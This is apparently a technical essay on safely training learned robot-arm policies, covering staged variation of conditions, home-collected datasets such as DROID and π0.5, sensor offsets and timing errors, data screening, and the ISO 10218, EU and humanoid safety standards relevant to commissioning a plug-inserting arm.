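Over all five dangerous instructions, including those about mixing cleaning products and throwing away valuables, refusal training cut the average from 39.6% to 0.4%. The success rate on harmless tasks stayed about the same. The trials required stand-ins because the first version would otherwise have completed the dangerous handover 82 times. A supervisor with an emergency stop still watched every trial because the real arm could hit someone.

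The power strip had an additional low-voltage circuit that detected when something touched its contacts, which restored the information lost by removing the mains power. On the plug arm, the same circuit could confirm a correct insertion and signal a dangerous contact with a bare pin.

A stand-in only needs to match the real hazard in the ways the robot can sense. An unlit cigarette may be enough for a robot with ordinary cameras, but a heat sensor would detect the difference. A soft mannequin can't show how much force a child could tolerate. A policy that refuses to hand a knife to a mannequin may only have learned to recognise that mannequin. In simulation, refusals failed mostly in pairs of tasks that looked alike, including handovers to a baby. Using several mannequins with different clothes and postures would make the real-world result more convincing.

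### Widening a designed environment

A well-controlled cell can produce a policy that works only there. Xiao and colleagues found a small example when they taught a real arm to pick up a cube. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 10 of 30 trials, and those trained on a skilled learned policy's attempts succeeded in 16 of 30. They often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and neither set of recordings included that situation.

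Changing the starting states solved the problem. The original, less skilled policy acted for a random number of steps before the skilled one took over, so the recordings included awkward positions and ways out of them. A policy trained on these recordings succeeded in all 30 trials. In simulation, later handovers helped more, up to about 60% of the way through an episode, after which the benefit declined.

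Developers can widen the range of other conditions in stages. For the plug arm, the first stage might use one plug and a fixed socket. The next could shift the socket by up to 5 centimetres and turn it by up to 15 degrees, the range Chen and colleagues used for object placement. Later stages could add different plugs, then lamps and daylight, and finally clutter or a socket mounted on a wall. The arm moves to the next stage when it succeeds in, say, 95 of 100 attempts without an increase in protective stops.

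Changing one condition at a time makes failures easier to explain. Gao and colleagues note that when the task, surroundings and robot change together, it is hard to tell what the robot needs to adapt to. But the conditions also have to be combined eventually, because a black plug that is easy to see in daylight may be invisible under a dim lamp. Ten plugs, five kinds of lighting and eight layouts give 400 combinations, and 25 attempts at each add 10,000 episodes.

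Some variations in the training data are more useful than others. When Yin and colleagues added more kinds of objects to the training data, their world model's predictions for unfamiliar fruit and blocks improved throughout, but the first third of the objects accounted for roughly 70 to 80% of the gain. A developer can check for the same pattern by reserving a few plugs, lamps and layouts for testing. If training on more plugs no longer improves results with the reserved ones, the remaining effort is better spent on varying the lighting or layout.

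Each stage can also introduce new hazards. A heavier plug lengthens the stopping distance, a wall socket adds another place where a hand can get trapped, and bright sunlight may interfere with an optical sensor that protects people. Someone therefore has to recheck the limits and stops before the arm starts the next stage. Even a careful sequence includes only what its designer thought of, and a designer listing plugs and lamps is unlikely to think of a child pulling on the cable. This is one reason developers also collect data in homes.

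## Learning from uncontrolled real-world sensor data

Uncontrolled data is sensor data recorded where the developer did not set the conditions or check the instruments. Control is a matter of degree. A developer may bring carefully checked cameras into a home and leave everything else as it is, or download videos without knowing what camera filmed them.

### Three sources with different risks

The recordings come from people, from robots that people steer, or from robots that learn while in use. Only the last two sources put a moving machine near bystanders during collection.

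| Source | Moving robot near bystanders | Main risk during collection | What the recordings often lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who wear cameras or carry a gripper with sensors | No | Loss of privacy | Robot commands and contact forces |
| Robots that people steer in homes or workplaces | Yes | The operator overlooks someone | Failures and contact forces |
| Robots that learn while in use | Yes | The policy makes a movement nobody has checked | Independent labels, and movements the policy avoids |

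*HubEgo-100K* (2026) is a collection of first-person video of people doing skilled work. Any physical danger from such recordings comes later, when a policy trained on them moves a real arm. A robot steered by an operator can hurt someone from the first day of recording, because an operator who watches through the robot's cameras may not see a child behind it. A robot that learns in use can also hurt someone while exploring. Both kinds of robot therefore need working stops, contact sensors and force limits before recording starts.

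### The case for recording in homes

The strongest argument for this data is that homes vary in ways no laboratory reproduces. Recordings from many homes include situations nobody would think to design, such as a socket that turns in crumbling plaster behind a sofa. If one home in 50 has a particular peculiarity, the chance of recording at least one such home is 6% with 3 homes and 88% with 104.

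In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested how far this variety helps. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence that controlled two-armed robots on wheels. Its training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots, laboratory tasks and pictures from the web.

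The team then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, often working for two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, averaged over ten trials for each task and home, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%. Black and colleagues report that the model succeeded consistently in every home.

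In a further experiment, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each version saw the same number of unique samples, so the versions with more locations didn't have more data. Performance generally improved with more locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as a control trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

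This is good evidence that varied training data can substitute for recordings from the home where the robot will work. But versions of the model trained without the other data sources did much worse, even with data from the test rooms, so recordings from homes were not enough by themselves. The scores also don't measure gentleness, so a plate dropped into the sink can score as well as one placed there carefully. The model receives camera images and joint positions but no force readings, and its commands go to simple controllers without additional collision detection.

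*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from a different robot. The dataset contains 76,000 successful demonstrations, about 350 hours, from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. Over twelve months, 50 people at 13 institutions collected them by steering Franka Panda arms on wheeled desks, all with the same hardware. A program chose each task at random from those possible in the scene, which kept collectors from favouring easy ones. It also prompted them to change the lighting, move the cameras or add objects.

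Khazatsky and colleagues tested the DROID data on six tasks, from closing a waffle maker to cooking lentils. For each task, they trained policies on an equal mix of DROID data and 50 to 150 task-specific demonstrations. These policies beat the next best method by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 points when the team added or swapped objects. With ten trials per task and about 60 per method, a 17-point difference is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

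They also compared two subsets of DROID with 7,362 demonstrations each. One came from only 20 scenes, while the other was a random sample of the whole dataset. Policies that used the varied subset did better in the changed conditions, and because the subsets were the same size, the advantage probably comes from the variety. But every policy failed when the team put extra objects inside the drawer in the desk-tidying task.

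Variety also makes it harder to keep data collection safe, because someone has to recheck the arm's stops and limits after each move. Collectors typically moved the arm after about 20 minutes of recording.

### How much variety helps

Li, Prakash and colleagues ran the most informative 2026 experiment on this question, reported in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*. They trained policies for six tasks, including stacking and pouring, in 3, 5 or 10 environments, each with its own object and background. They then ran 15 trials in each of four new environments per task. Some policies also learned from 28 hours of hand movements in 532 first-person cooking videos.

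| Training environments | Robot demonstrations per task | Success with robot data only | Success with cooking videos added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 250 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 500 | 54% | 66% |

The videos helped most when robot data was scarce. With three environments, adding the videos raised success more than adding two environments and 100 demonstrations, but less than adding seven environments and 350 demonstrations. Because the number of demonstrations grew along with the number of environments, the rise from 12% to 54% does not isolate the effect of more varied environments.

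An earlier experiment that *HubEgo-100K* summarises better separates the effects of variety and quantity. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations of environment and object, performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per combination. Policies trained on 32 combinations succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new places. After the first 50 demonstrations in one kitchen, moving to another kitchen was therefore more useful than recording more in the same one.

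Other results conflict with this. Increasing the number of simulated environments in *MolmoB0T* (2026) had little effect on success when the number of simulated demonstrations stayed at 50,000. Its developers suggest that differences in shape and interaction matter more than the visual differences a new room provides. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) finds that a wider range of tasks helps predictably, but disputes the general rule that more diverse data is better. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a policy may work in many places and still lack precision, because precision depends on the movement data.

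These findings are consistent if variety helps only when it affects the task. For the arm with the plug, seeing a hundred wallpapers probably helps less than practicing on ten sockets of different stiffness. Real homes differ in both, whereas simulated rooms may differ only in wallpaper.

π0.5 and DROID also had an advantage that much uncontrolled data lacks. The homes and offices varied, but the developers chose the robots and cameras, and people steered the arms. Neither result shows that recordings from unchecked instruments would work as well.

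### A wrist sensor with a 5-newton offset

Suppose a wrist sensor reads 5 newtons when nothing touches the gripper. If someone then steers the arm to press a plug against a socket with 10 newtons, the sensor records 15. The 5-newton error is an offset, a constant amount added to every reading.

Its effect is easiest to follow in a policy whose output is a force. Hechtl, Blei and colleagues (2026), in *Wrench-ACT*, present such a policy, which sends forces and torques directly to a force controller. A policy of this type that imitates the faulty recording asks for 15 newtons. The controller then pushes until the robot's own sensor reads 15, so the true force is

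F = F_demo + b_rec − b_robot,

where F_demo is the force the person applied, b_rec is the offset of the sensor that made the recording, and b_robot is the offset of the sensor on the robot in use.

| Offset in the recording | Offset on the robot in use | Label for a 10 N contact | Force the robot applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 N | 10 N |
| +5 N | None | 15 N | 15 N |
| +5 N | +5 N | 15 N | 10 N |
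| +5 N | −5 N | 15 N | 20 N |
| −5 N | None | 5 N | 5 N |

If the same faulty sensor supplies both the training data and the readings used to control the robot, the errors cancel and tests on that robot show no problem. The fault appears when a technician replaces or recalibrates the sensor and the arm suddenly presses 50% harder.

The offset also affects movement through the air. The demonstrator applied no force there, but the recorded force is 5 newtons, so the policy commands 5 newtons with nothing to push against. With ten kilograms of moving mass and no damping, the arm would reach about 0.3 metres per second within ten centimetres.

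More recordings from the faulty sensor do not reduce its 5-newton offset. If the errors were instead random and about 5 newtons in size, the average of 100 independent labels would be wrong by only about 0.5 newtons. If half of the recordings come from a good sensor and half from the faulty one, a policy that learns the average outputs 12.5 newtons, a force that nobody demonstrated.

A policy that outputs positions can be affected by the same error if it has learned to stop pushing at a certain reading. The protective limits can be wrong too. If the robot's sensor reads 5 newtons too low, a 50-newton limit based on that sensor lets the arm press with 55 newtons. Giving the safety controller a separate sensor keeps one sensor's error from affecting both the policy and the limits.

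The offset drifts over time. *FACTR 2* (2026) compared several ways of estimating outside forces on a Franka arm. In free motion, two of the estimates drifted away from the correct value of zero. During contact, one of these two, a disturbance observer, differed from the arm's built-in estimate by an average of 1.47 newton-metres per joint, equivalent to about 3 newtons acting half a metre from the joint. The built-in estimate is an imperfect reference, since it was wrong by an average of 0.45 newton-metres in free motion.

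### Readings that are late or missing

Accurate sensors can still mislead a learner if their readings aren't aligned in time. Gao and colleagues note that cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors differ in rate, noise and delay. Suppose a robot arm lowers a plug toward a socket at 0.25 metres per second, and each camera image reaches the recorder 100 milliseconds late. When the pins touch the socket, the force reading jumps, but the image stored with it shows the plug 2.5 centimetres above the socket. A policy trained on this data may learn to start pressing before the plug reaches the socket.

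Cheap arms add their own errors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) used a low-cost arm with play in its joints, delayed control and an imperfect match between camera and arm positions. Small errors can add up over a long task, and unstable movement was the main source of failure for the four policies they tested. Recordings from privately owned robots are likely to contain more such errors than recordings from a research arm.

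Real-world robot datasets often lack force readings. DROID contains images, joint positions and speeds, and gripper positions, but no contact forces. A light touch and a hard push on a rigid socket can look almost identical in such a recording.

*FILIC* (2025) tested a real robot with and without an estimate of the force at the gripper, running 30 trials for each task and type of input. Adding the estimate to the images and positions raised the success rate by 33 percentage points on a plug task and by 40 to 53 points on three others. *FACTR 2* found that the *FILIC* estimate drifts in free motion, so even an imperfect force signal can be much better than none.

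The difference between a robot arm's commanded and actual positions can partly replace a force sensor. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and stops 2 millimetres short of its target, it is probably pressing with 10 newtons. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses this difference as an input, but warns that the difference indicates force only during slow, steady contact. At other times it can reflect friction, delay or a heavy load.

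Hechtl and colleagues found that policies learned better when the person steering the robot could feel the contact forces through the controls. Without that feedback, the operator may push harder than necessary, and the policy learns to use the same excessive force.

### Accidental correlations

An accidental correlation is a link in the training data that has no bearing on the task. Suppose the homes with white sockets happen to have loose contacts, and the homes with brown sockets have stiff contacts. A policy can learn to push gently on white sockets and hard on brown ones without using the force sensor. If the next home has a loose brown socket, the policy will push too hard on it.

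Such coincidences are likely when there are few homes. If an irrelevant feature, such as the socket's colour, varies at random between two options, it has a one-in-eight chance of matching the stiffness in all 3 homes. Out of 1,000 such features, about 125 would match perfectly. With 10 homes, only about one would. Recording more episodes in the same 3 homes removes none of these matches, which may be one reason why new places help more than extra demonstrations. In practice, more homes are needed because real features are less independent than this. For example, old houses tend to have sockets that are both yellowed and worn out.

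Yu and Qiu found in preliminary experiments that policies could use correlations that held only under particular conditions to complete tasks meant to test their understanding of object properties or positions. The researchers therefore redesigned the tasks to measure how well the arm moved.

Policies can also rely so heavily on camera images that they neglect other sensors, a problem *FACTR* (2025) describes with force readings. Its method blurs the images early in training and sharpens them gradually, so the policy has to use force from the start. This improved results with unfamiliar objects, but noisy torque readings limit the method in tasks that need delicate force.

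### Missing failures and wrong success labels

Skilled operators seldom let a plug get stuck at an angle, so their recordings rarely show how to free it. *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher* (2026) argues that fluent demonstrations in general have this problem, because they mostly show the easy part, carrying the object, and show little of the alignment that decides success. Giving the policy a compact description of recent motion raised success across six real tasks from 50.0% to 62.2% with the same fluent recordings. This recovered most of the benefit of slower, more deliberate demonstrations.

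Data collectors can create difficulties on purpose. *Workhorse* (2026), which teaches a humanoid robot from human movements, disturbed the object during recording but never the demonstrator, so every recorded movement was intentional. On the plug arm, an assistant could shift the socket with a stick while the operator aligns the plug.

Developers also sometimes remove failures from training data. The DROID collectors marked about 16,000 attempts, roughly 17% of the total, as unsuccessful. The team published these attempts but left them out of policy training. Excluding failures is reasonable for imitation, but a program that learns to predict collisions or judge success needs them, as the world models in PlayWorld did.

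A success label can also be wrong. In DROID, the person steering the arm decided whether the attempt had succeeded. If an operator watching through a camera regularly accepts a plug that is 3 millimetres short of fully seated, the policy learns to stop there.

According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, a label that records only task success can be correct and still hide whether the robot let the object slip or squeezed it too hard. The survey also finds that datasets consist mostly of short tasks with little contact, so the recordings are weakest where force matters most.

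### A policy that confirms its own habits

A robot that learns in use produces its own training data, which mostly shows what it already does. Suppose its arm can approach a socket from the left, which works 80% of the time, or from the right, which works 90% of the time. At first it approaches from the left in 90 of 100 attempts. It succeeds 72 times from the left and 9 times from the right, so if it learns by copying its successes, 89% of its examples show the worse approach.

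Copying corrects the habit, but slowly. The ratio of left to right shrinks by a factor of 1.125 in each round of 100 attempts, so the right-hand approach would take 19 rounds to become as common as the left. If the policy always chooses the approach that is more common in its data, it stops using the right-hand one after the first round, and later recordings contain no new examples of it to learn from.

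Xiao and colleagues trained cube-picking policies on recordings of a skilled policy's attempts. These policies had a related problem, because the recordings lacked the corner positions where the gripper got stuck.

The habit can also affect the labels. If the robot judges its own success and wrongly accepts a half-inserted plug, it stores the attempt as a good example and makes more attempts like it. A developer can break this cycle by measuring success with an instrument outside the policy, such as the low-voltage circuit in the socket, and by reserving some attempts for less common approaches. The force and speed limits must also cover those attempts.

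### Tampering and people who did not agree to be recorded

Anyone who can add or change recordings can deliberately corrupt the data. Corrupted data may leave ordinary behaviour intact and cause a wrong movement only in rare circumstances, so a good average success rate does not rule out corruption. Developers can limit the risk by restricting who may contribute, storing the origin of each recording, checking files for later changes and keeping a trusted set of recordings for comparison. Tampering can also happen after training. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) manipulated camera images during simulated use and found that the robot often could not recover after the manipulation ended. Force limits that don't depend on the policy protect people in both cases, because they apply whatever caused the command.

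Recording in homes and workplaces also captures people who never agreed to it, such as visitors, children and delivery drivers, even if the resident has signed a consent form. An employee may have agreed only because refusing seemed risky. The cameras can also pick up letters, medicines and computer screens.

DROID's team blurred faces before publishing the raw video. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* reports that the process of blurring and copying the files had missed 20% of the episodes, which the team was working to upload. Other clues to people's identities remain, since the rooms are still visible and DROID's records include a building name and an identifier for the person who collected the data.

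The surest protection is to record only people who have agreed. A collector can ask everyone present for permission, show clearly when the cameras are on and pause recording when someone enters. Deleting a recording later is less effective, because a policy already trained on it does not change until someone retrains it without that recording.

### Screening recordings before training

Some faults leave traces that a program can find before training.

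A force sensor is the easiest to check. The arm holds the gripper still in a few known postures before and after each session, and a program compares the readings with the gripper's weight. If the error is 5 newtons both times, the program can subtract it, so a label of 15 newtons becomes 10. If the error grows steadily from zero to 5 newtons over eight hours, the program can subtract 2.5 newtons at the midpoint. If the error jumps at an unknown moment, perhaps because of a collision, discarding that session's force readings is safer.

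For cameras, the program can calculate where the gripper should appear in the image:

s(u, v, 1) = K T⁻¹ p.

Here p is the gripper's position relative to the robot's base. T⁻¹ converts it into the camera's coordinates, and K describes the lens. Dividing the result by s, the gripper's distance from the camera, gives the gripper's image coordinates, u and v. If the calculated point lies beside the gripper in the image, the calibration is wrong.

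Such errors occur even in well-organised projects. The first release of DROID contained noisy camera calibrations, and the team later produced more accurate ones for about 36,000 episodes, nearly half of the dataset. Noisy calibration matters most to methods that turn images into three-dimensional positions, and the policies in DROID's own tests used the images directly.

Aligning sensor data in time starts with a common clock. *FOMI* (2026) describes a hand-held device with a camera that takes 100 images per second, a position tracker that takes 120 readings per second and joint sensors that take 200. One computer timestamps every reading, and a program picks the reading nearest in time from each sensor 80 times per second. The program flags gaps of more than 20 milliseconds between images as lost frames.

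A time given on arrival still includes the sensor's own delay. *DexUMI* (2025) therefore measures the delay of each sensor and subtracts it:

t_capture = t_receive − l_sensor.

If the camera's delay l_sensor is 100 milliseconds, this moves each image back 100 milliseconds, to the moment it shows. Devices with separate clocks can be synchronised using an event that both detect. In *Workhorse*, the demonstrator clapped three times at the start of each session, and a program matched the sound on the video to the movement of trackers on the hands. The remaining difference was 5.5 milliseconds, in which the plug in the earlier example would move only 1.4 millimetres.

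Contact and stop logs can correct labels based on appearance. If the operator marked an insertion as successful but the log shows a sideways force of 70 newtons, the program can relabel it as a success with excessive force and keep it out of imitation training. Data from the seconds before a protective stop can be used to train a collision predictor. This requires the log to use the same clock as the cameras.

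Simple filters can remove bad episodes. *MolmoAct2* (2026) used only DROID episodes that were marked successful, had a valid instruction and contained no long pauses. Its developers also rewrote the instructions, and 74,604 episodes remained. For the last stage of π0.5's training, Black and colleagues kept only successful robot episodes below a certain length.

Filtering episodes by length is risky for plug insertion. If a clean insertion takes 10 seconds and one that includes freeing a jammed plug takes 18, a 15-second limit removes every example of the recovery. A person should look at a sample of the removed episodes, and the program should store them separately for other uses.

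Some recordings have to be kept out of training for testing. The data should be split by home, because a policy has an unfair advantage in a kitchen where it has trained. Scene labels can be misleading. The DROID software generated 2,080 scene numbers, but the team later found only 564 distinct scenes, partly because collectors had labelled changes wrongly or returned to the same place. A random split by scene number would have put many kitchens in both the training and the test set. *EgoVerse* (2026), a dataset of human recordings, uses a stricter test, on scenes recorded by other laboratories.

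A robot can collect data during use without immediately changing its policy. In offline updating, the developer checks the new recordings, trains a copy of the policy and tests it on the held-out homes, then on a real arm behind a screen. The copy replaces the old policy only after these steps, and the old policy stays available in case the new one does worse. Gao and colleagues also separate training from use, and say that updated policies need validation before release.

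The drawback is slower fixes. A robot that jams a plug every morning may keep doing so for weeks, while one that learns on the spot might stop within a day. But a policy that learns on the spot may also get worse overnight and be in use the next morning before anyone has checked it. Until the update is ready, the developer can switch off the failing task or lower its speed limit, which solves the immediate problem without adding new learned behaviour.

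### What cleaner data changes

Li and colleagues provide the clearest measured comparison. They trained policies on the same cooking videos with two sets of hand positions. For the first set, a program estimated the positions from the head camera alone. For the second, they combined that camera with four or five others around the room, discarded positions on which the cameras disagreed too much, and filled short gaps. All policies were also trained on robot data from three environments.

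| Task | Robot data only | With noisy hand positions | With accurate hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Stack | 10% | 10% | 48% |
| Pull | 15% | 48% | 63% |
| Reorient | 12% | 15% | 38% |
| Book | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Pour | 5% | 2% | 27% |
| Average | 12% | 25% | 42% |

The noisy positions helped on some tasks, so imperfect data can be better than none. They did not help in stacking and pouring, where small position errors matter more. The averages have wide margins of error, plus or minus 17 and 12 percentage points. But Li and colleagues also added artificial noise to the accurate positions, and the benefit shrank as the noise increased, so accuracy probably caused the difference.

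In the same experiments, policies trained on 145 hours of controlled laboratory recordings of people averaged a 19% success rate, less than half the rate of policies trained on 28 hours of natural cooking videos with accurate hand positions. Varied scenes with good measurements were therefore more useful than five times as much laboratory data, although the two datasets differed in more than the variety of their scenes.

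This evidence supports correcting measurements, but the case for deleting whole episodes is weaker. Khazatsky and colleagues say that leaving out failed attempts works well in practice, but that is an observation from building DROID's policies, not a controlled comparison. A proper test would train one policy on all the recordings, one on the screened recordings and one on a random subset the size of the screened set, to separate the effects of data quality and quantity. It should evaluate the policies in homes missing from all three sets and measure peak contact force as well as success rate, since a policy trained on unscreened data might seat the plug just as often while pressing much harder.

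## What standards, law and good practice require before training

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, describes much of the protection an arm needs before training. In the current edition, from 2025, Part 1 covers the robot as sold, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, bench, sensors and fences. The standard is voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

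### What ISO 10218 asks of the robot and the installation

The 2025 edition makes requirements for safety functions explicit where the old one often implied them, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The previous edition demanded performance level d for safety functions in general. Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Part 2 now lists the functions separately, each with a default level:

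| Safety function | Status | Default performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | c |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | d |
| Limit of 250 mm/s at reduced speed | Mandatory | d |
| Enabling switch | Mandatory under certain conditions | d |

The emergency stop probably has the lowest level because it backs up the other safeguards. The four-part chain in the earlier example reached only level c, which would be enough for the emergency stop but not for a stop triggered by a contact sensor. A designer may depart from the defaults after a more thorough risk assessment, which also requires more paperwork.

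Part 1 divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. All other robots are Class II, almost certainly including the arm with the plug. Part 1 includes a test for the largest force a Class I robot can exert, so a manufacturer cannot simply declare an arm weak.

Part 2 incorporates most of the 2016 specification on contact between robots and the people who work with them. It sets force limits for broad contact and pressure limits for edges and points. Part 1 does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be tested as safe for shared work. For example, an arm advertised as safe around people may still be dangerous when it holds a plug with bare metal pins.

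Two additions matter especially for long training runs: a safety function for normal stops, and cybersecurity. A normal stop, for example at the end of a shift, must bring the machine to rest without dropping its load. Umbreit says the function should also discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Cybersecurity matters because a training computer is often connected to a network and runs code that changes daily. If that computer can also change the speed limit in the safety controller, an intruder or a programming mistake can remove the protection. Changing the safety settings should therefore require a login that the training program does not have.

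### Whether a research cell is covered

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) applies to robots in an "industrial environment", meaning workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. It does not apply to consumer products, service robots that the public can access, medical robots or military robots, among others. For an arm on a mobile base, it does not cover hazards from the base driving around.

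The list of exclusions does not include research. A locked laboratory where trained employees work with an industrial arm fits the definition well, even if the laboratory makes no products, but an open day for schoolchildren does not fit it. Students are a doubtful case because they may be adults without being employees, and a university would be sensible to give them the same protection as staff.

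ISO 10218-1 does not cover a robot arm that practises in somebody's kitchen. Its safety principles can still be used for other robots, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview from the American standards institute ANSI. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and a new edition was in the approval phase in June 2026. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial uses and takes physical contact with people into account.

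### European law and components that learn

If the European Commission has listed a standard in the Official Journal, authorities in the European Union presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission added both parts of ISO 10218:2025 to the list on 7 September 2026, but only under the Machinery Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) also repeals that list from 20 January 2027, when Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Directive.

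The listing therefore lasts about four and a half months. The engineering in the standard remains just as useful afterwards, but the legal presumption then requires a new listing under the Regulation. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to write or revise standards for this purpose (*Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025).

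The Regulation requires an independent body, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. It also requires a machine with a learning control system to stay within the task and space that the manufacturer defined. Machines specially built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory are exempt. A one-off prototype may qualify, but a standard commercial arm probably does not, even if a university buys it. Employers have separate duties to protect their staff whether or not a machine is exempt.

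The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classed an AI safety component as high-risk if the machine needed an independent assessment. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, so a manufacturer should check the amended text for which duties apply to machinery and when they begin.

These rules make it important to distinguish a learned policy from a learned safety component. Suppose the plug arm has a neural network, in addition to its policy, that stops the arm when it detects a hand in the camera image. If nothing else would stop the arm in time, the network performs a safety function, and its mistakes can injure someone. If a laser scanner and fixed force limits already provide enough protection, the network only prevents unnecessary contact.

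A developer can check whether any safety function depends on the network by assuming that the network produces the worst possible output. If the remaining safeguards still prevent injury, none does. The same test applies to the policy. If the developer claims that the arm is safe because the policy has learned to approach hands slowly, the policy becomes a safety component, and each round of training changes that component. It is also unclear when a network counts as learning under the Regulation, because one could argue that its behaviour no longer changes once training ends. Developers can avoid that argument by keeping all learned software out of the safety functions.

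### Standards for robots that fall without power

No existing standard fully covers balancing robots. According to a project proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not address industrial workplaces. ISO approved work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028.

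She gave that date in February 2026, and by June a draft had gone out to the committee for comment. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. A second part, on installing such robots, will follow.

The draft would not have covered most of the humanoid mishaps of 2025 and 2026. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover restaurants, festivals or tourist attractions. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A research laboratory that trains a walking policy fits the scope better, but has no finished standard to follow yet.

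The drafters also have to decide how specific the standards should be. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), from a supplier that takes part in the standards work, says the aim is to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That suits a field where designs change quickly, but an outcome such as "falls without injuring anyone" is only useful with an agreed test. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* summarises the findings of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, which called for new tests of stability and falling.

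China may set binding rules sooner. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported in August on a draft plan to write at least 100 standards by 2028, including some on safety and testing. On 2 December, the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, according to Xinhua. Two concern mechanical and electrical safety. Another, on ethical design, would require robots to get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact and to automatically protect privacy in private situations. The nine standards are still only planned, so developers cannot yet test a robot against them.

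### A standard for humanoid datasets

A separate ISO group is drafting a standard for the recordings that humanoid robots learn from. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets* (2026) describes the committee draft, ISO/CD 26264-1, which covers a dataset from planning to deletion and includes requirements for quality, security and privacy. According to ISO, the draft applies to training, validation and testing data for legged and wheeled humanoids in industry, services and medicine.

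Drawing on their own work on the draft standard, Liu, Qin and colleagues argue in *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) that progress depends on whether physical experience can accumulate across robots, tasks and organisations. This is plausible, because a recording of a 15-newton push is of little use to another laboratory that does not know the sensor had a 5-newton offset. But they have an interest in the standard's success, and nobody has yet shown that robots trained on compliant data perform better. Good records could make a policy less likely to push too hard, but they cannot stop a robot arm that is already doing so.

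### Commissioning the arm with the plug

Commissioning is the set of checks between installing a machine and using it. OSHA advises employers to complete acceptance tests on site before a robot application first starts up. Microsoft's laboratory rules require its health and safety staff to approve a risk assessment before work begins. They also require a start-up plan with mechanical, electrical and operational tests, with and without power.

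For the arm with the plug, the sequence could look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | What the team does | What blocks the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess hazards | Lists what the arm could hit, trap, drop or break if the policy sent the worst command the limits allow | A serious hazard has no safeguard independent of the policy |
| 2. Test each stop | Triggers the button, door switch, scanner and watchdog, and disconnects each wire loop in turn | A trigger fails, the arm sags, or it moves again without a separate reset |
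| 3. Calibrate and trip each contact sensor | Hangs a known weight from the gripper, then pushes on every sensor with a force gauge | A reading is wrong by more than 1 newton, or a 10-newton limit trips outside 9 to 11 newtons |
| 4. Measure stopping distance | Stops the arm ten times at full speed, with its heaviest load and in its worst posture | The longest stop needs more room than there is |
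| 5. Run scripted moves | Repeats the insertion at no more than 250 mm/s, then aims ten centimetres behind the socket plate | The force plate reads more than 50 newtons, or the arm leaves its workspace |
| 6. Let the policy explore | Starts with short, slow sessions and a person at the button outside the screen | A limit fails, or the log misses a contact |

Everyone stays out of the arm's reach during steps 2, 4 and 5, because the safeguards being tested might not work. Step 2 starts with the motors unpowered, so a wiring mistake cannot move the arm, and continues at low speed.

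Successful test stops are limited evidence that a stop circuit is reliable. A circuit that fails one time in four would still pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time. Such tests are good at finding loose wires, wrong settings and unconnected buttons. Protection against rare faults comes from rated parts, duplicated channels and automatic fault detection.

The force at which each contact sensor trips needs an upper and a lower tolerance. A wrist sensor that trips at 15 newtons instead of 10 allows too much force, while one that trips at 5 produces the false stops that can teach a policy to hurry. The team should also unplug each protective sensor and check that doing so stops the arm, as it must. They should then drive the arm gently into a firmly mounted gauge, because a slow push with a gauge does not test the reaction time. If a hand could get trapped there and the peak force exceeds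 the limit for a trapped hand, the team must not move on to the next step, even if the sensor tripped at the right reading.

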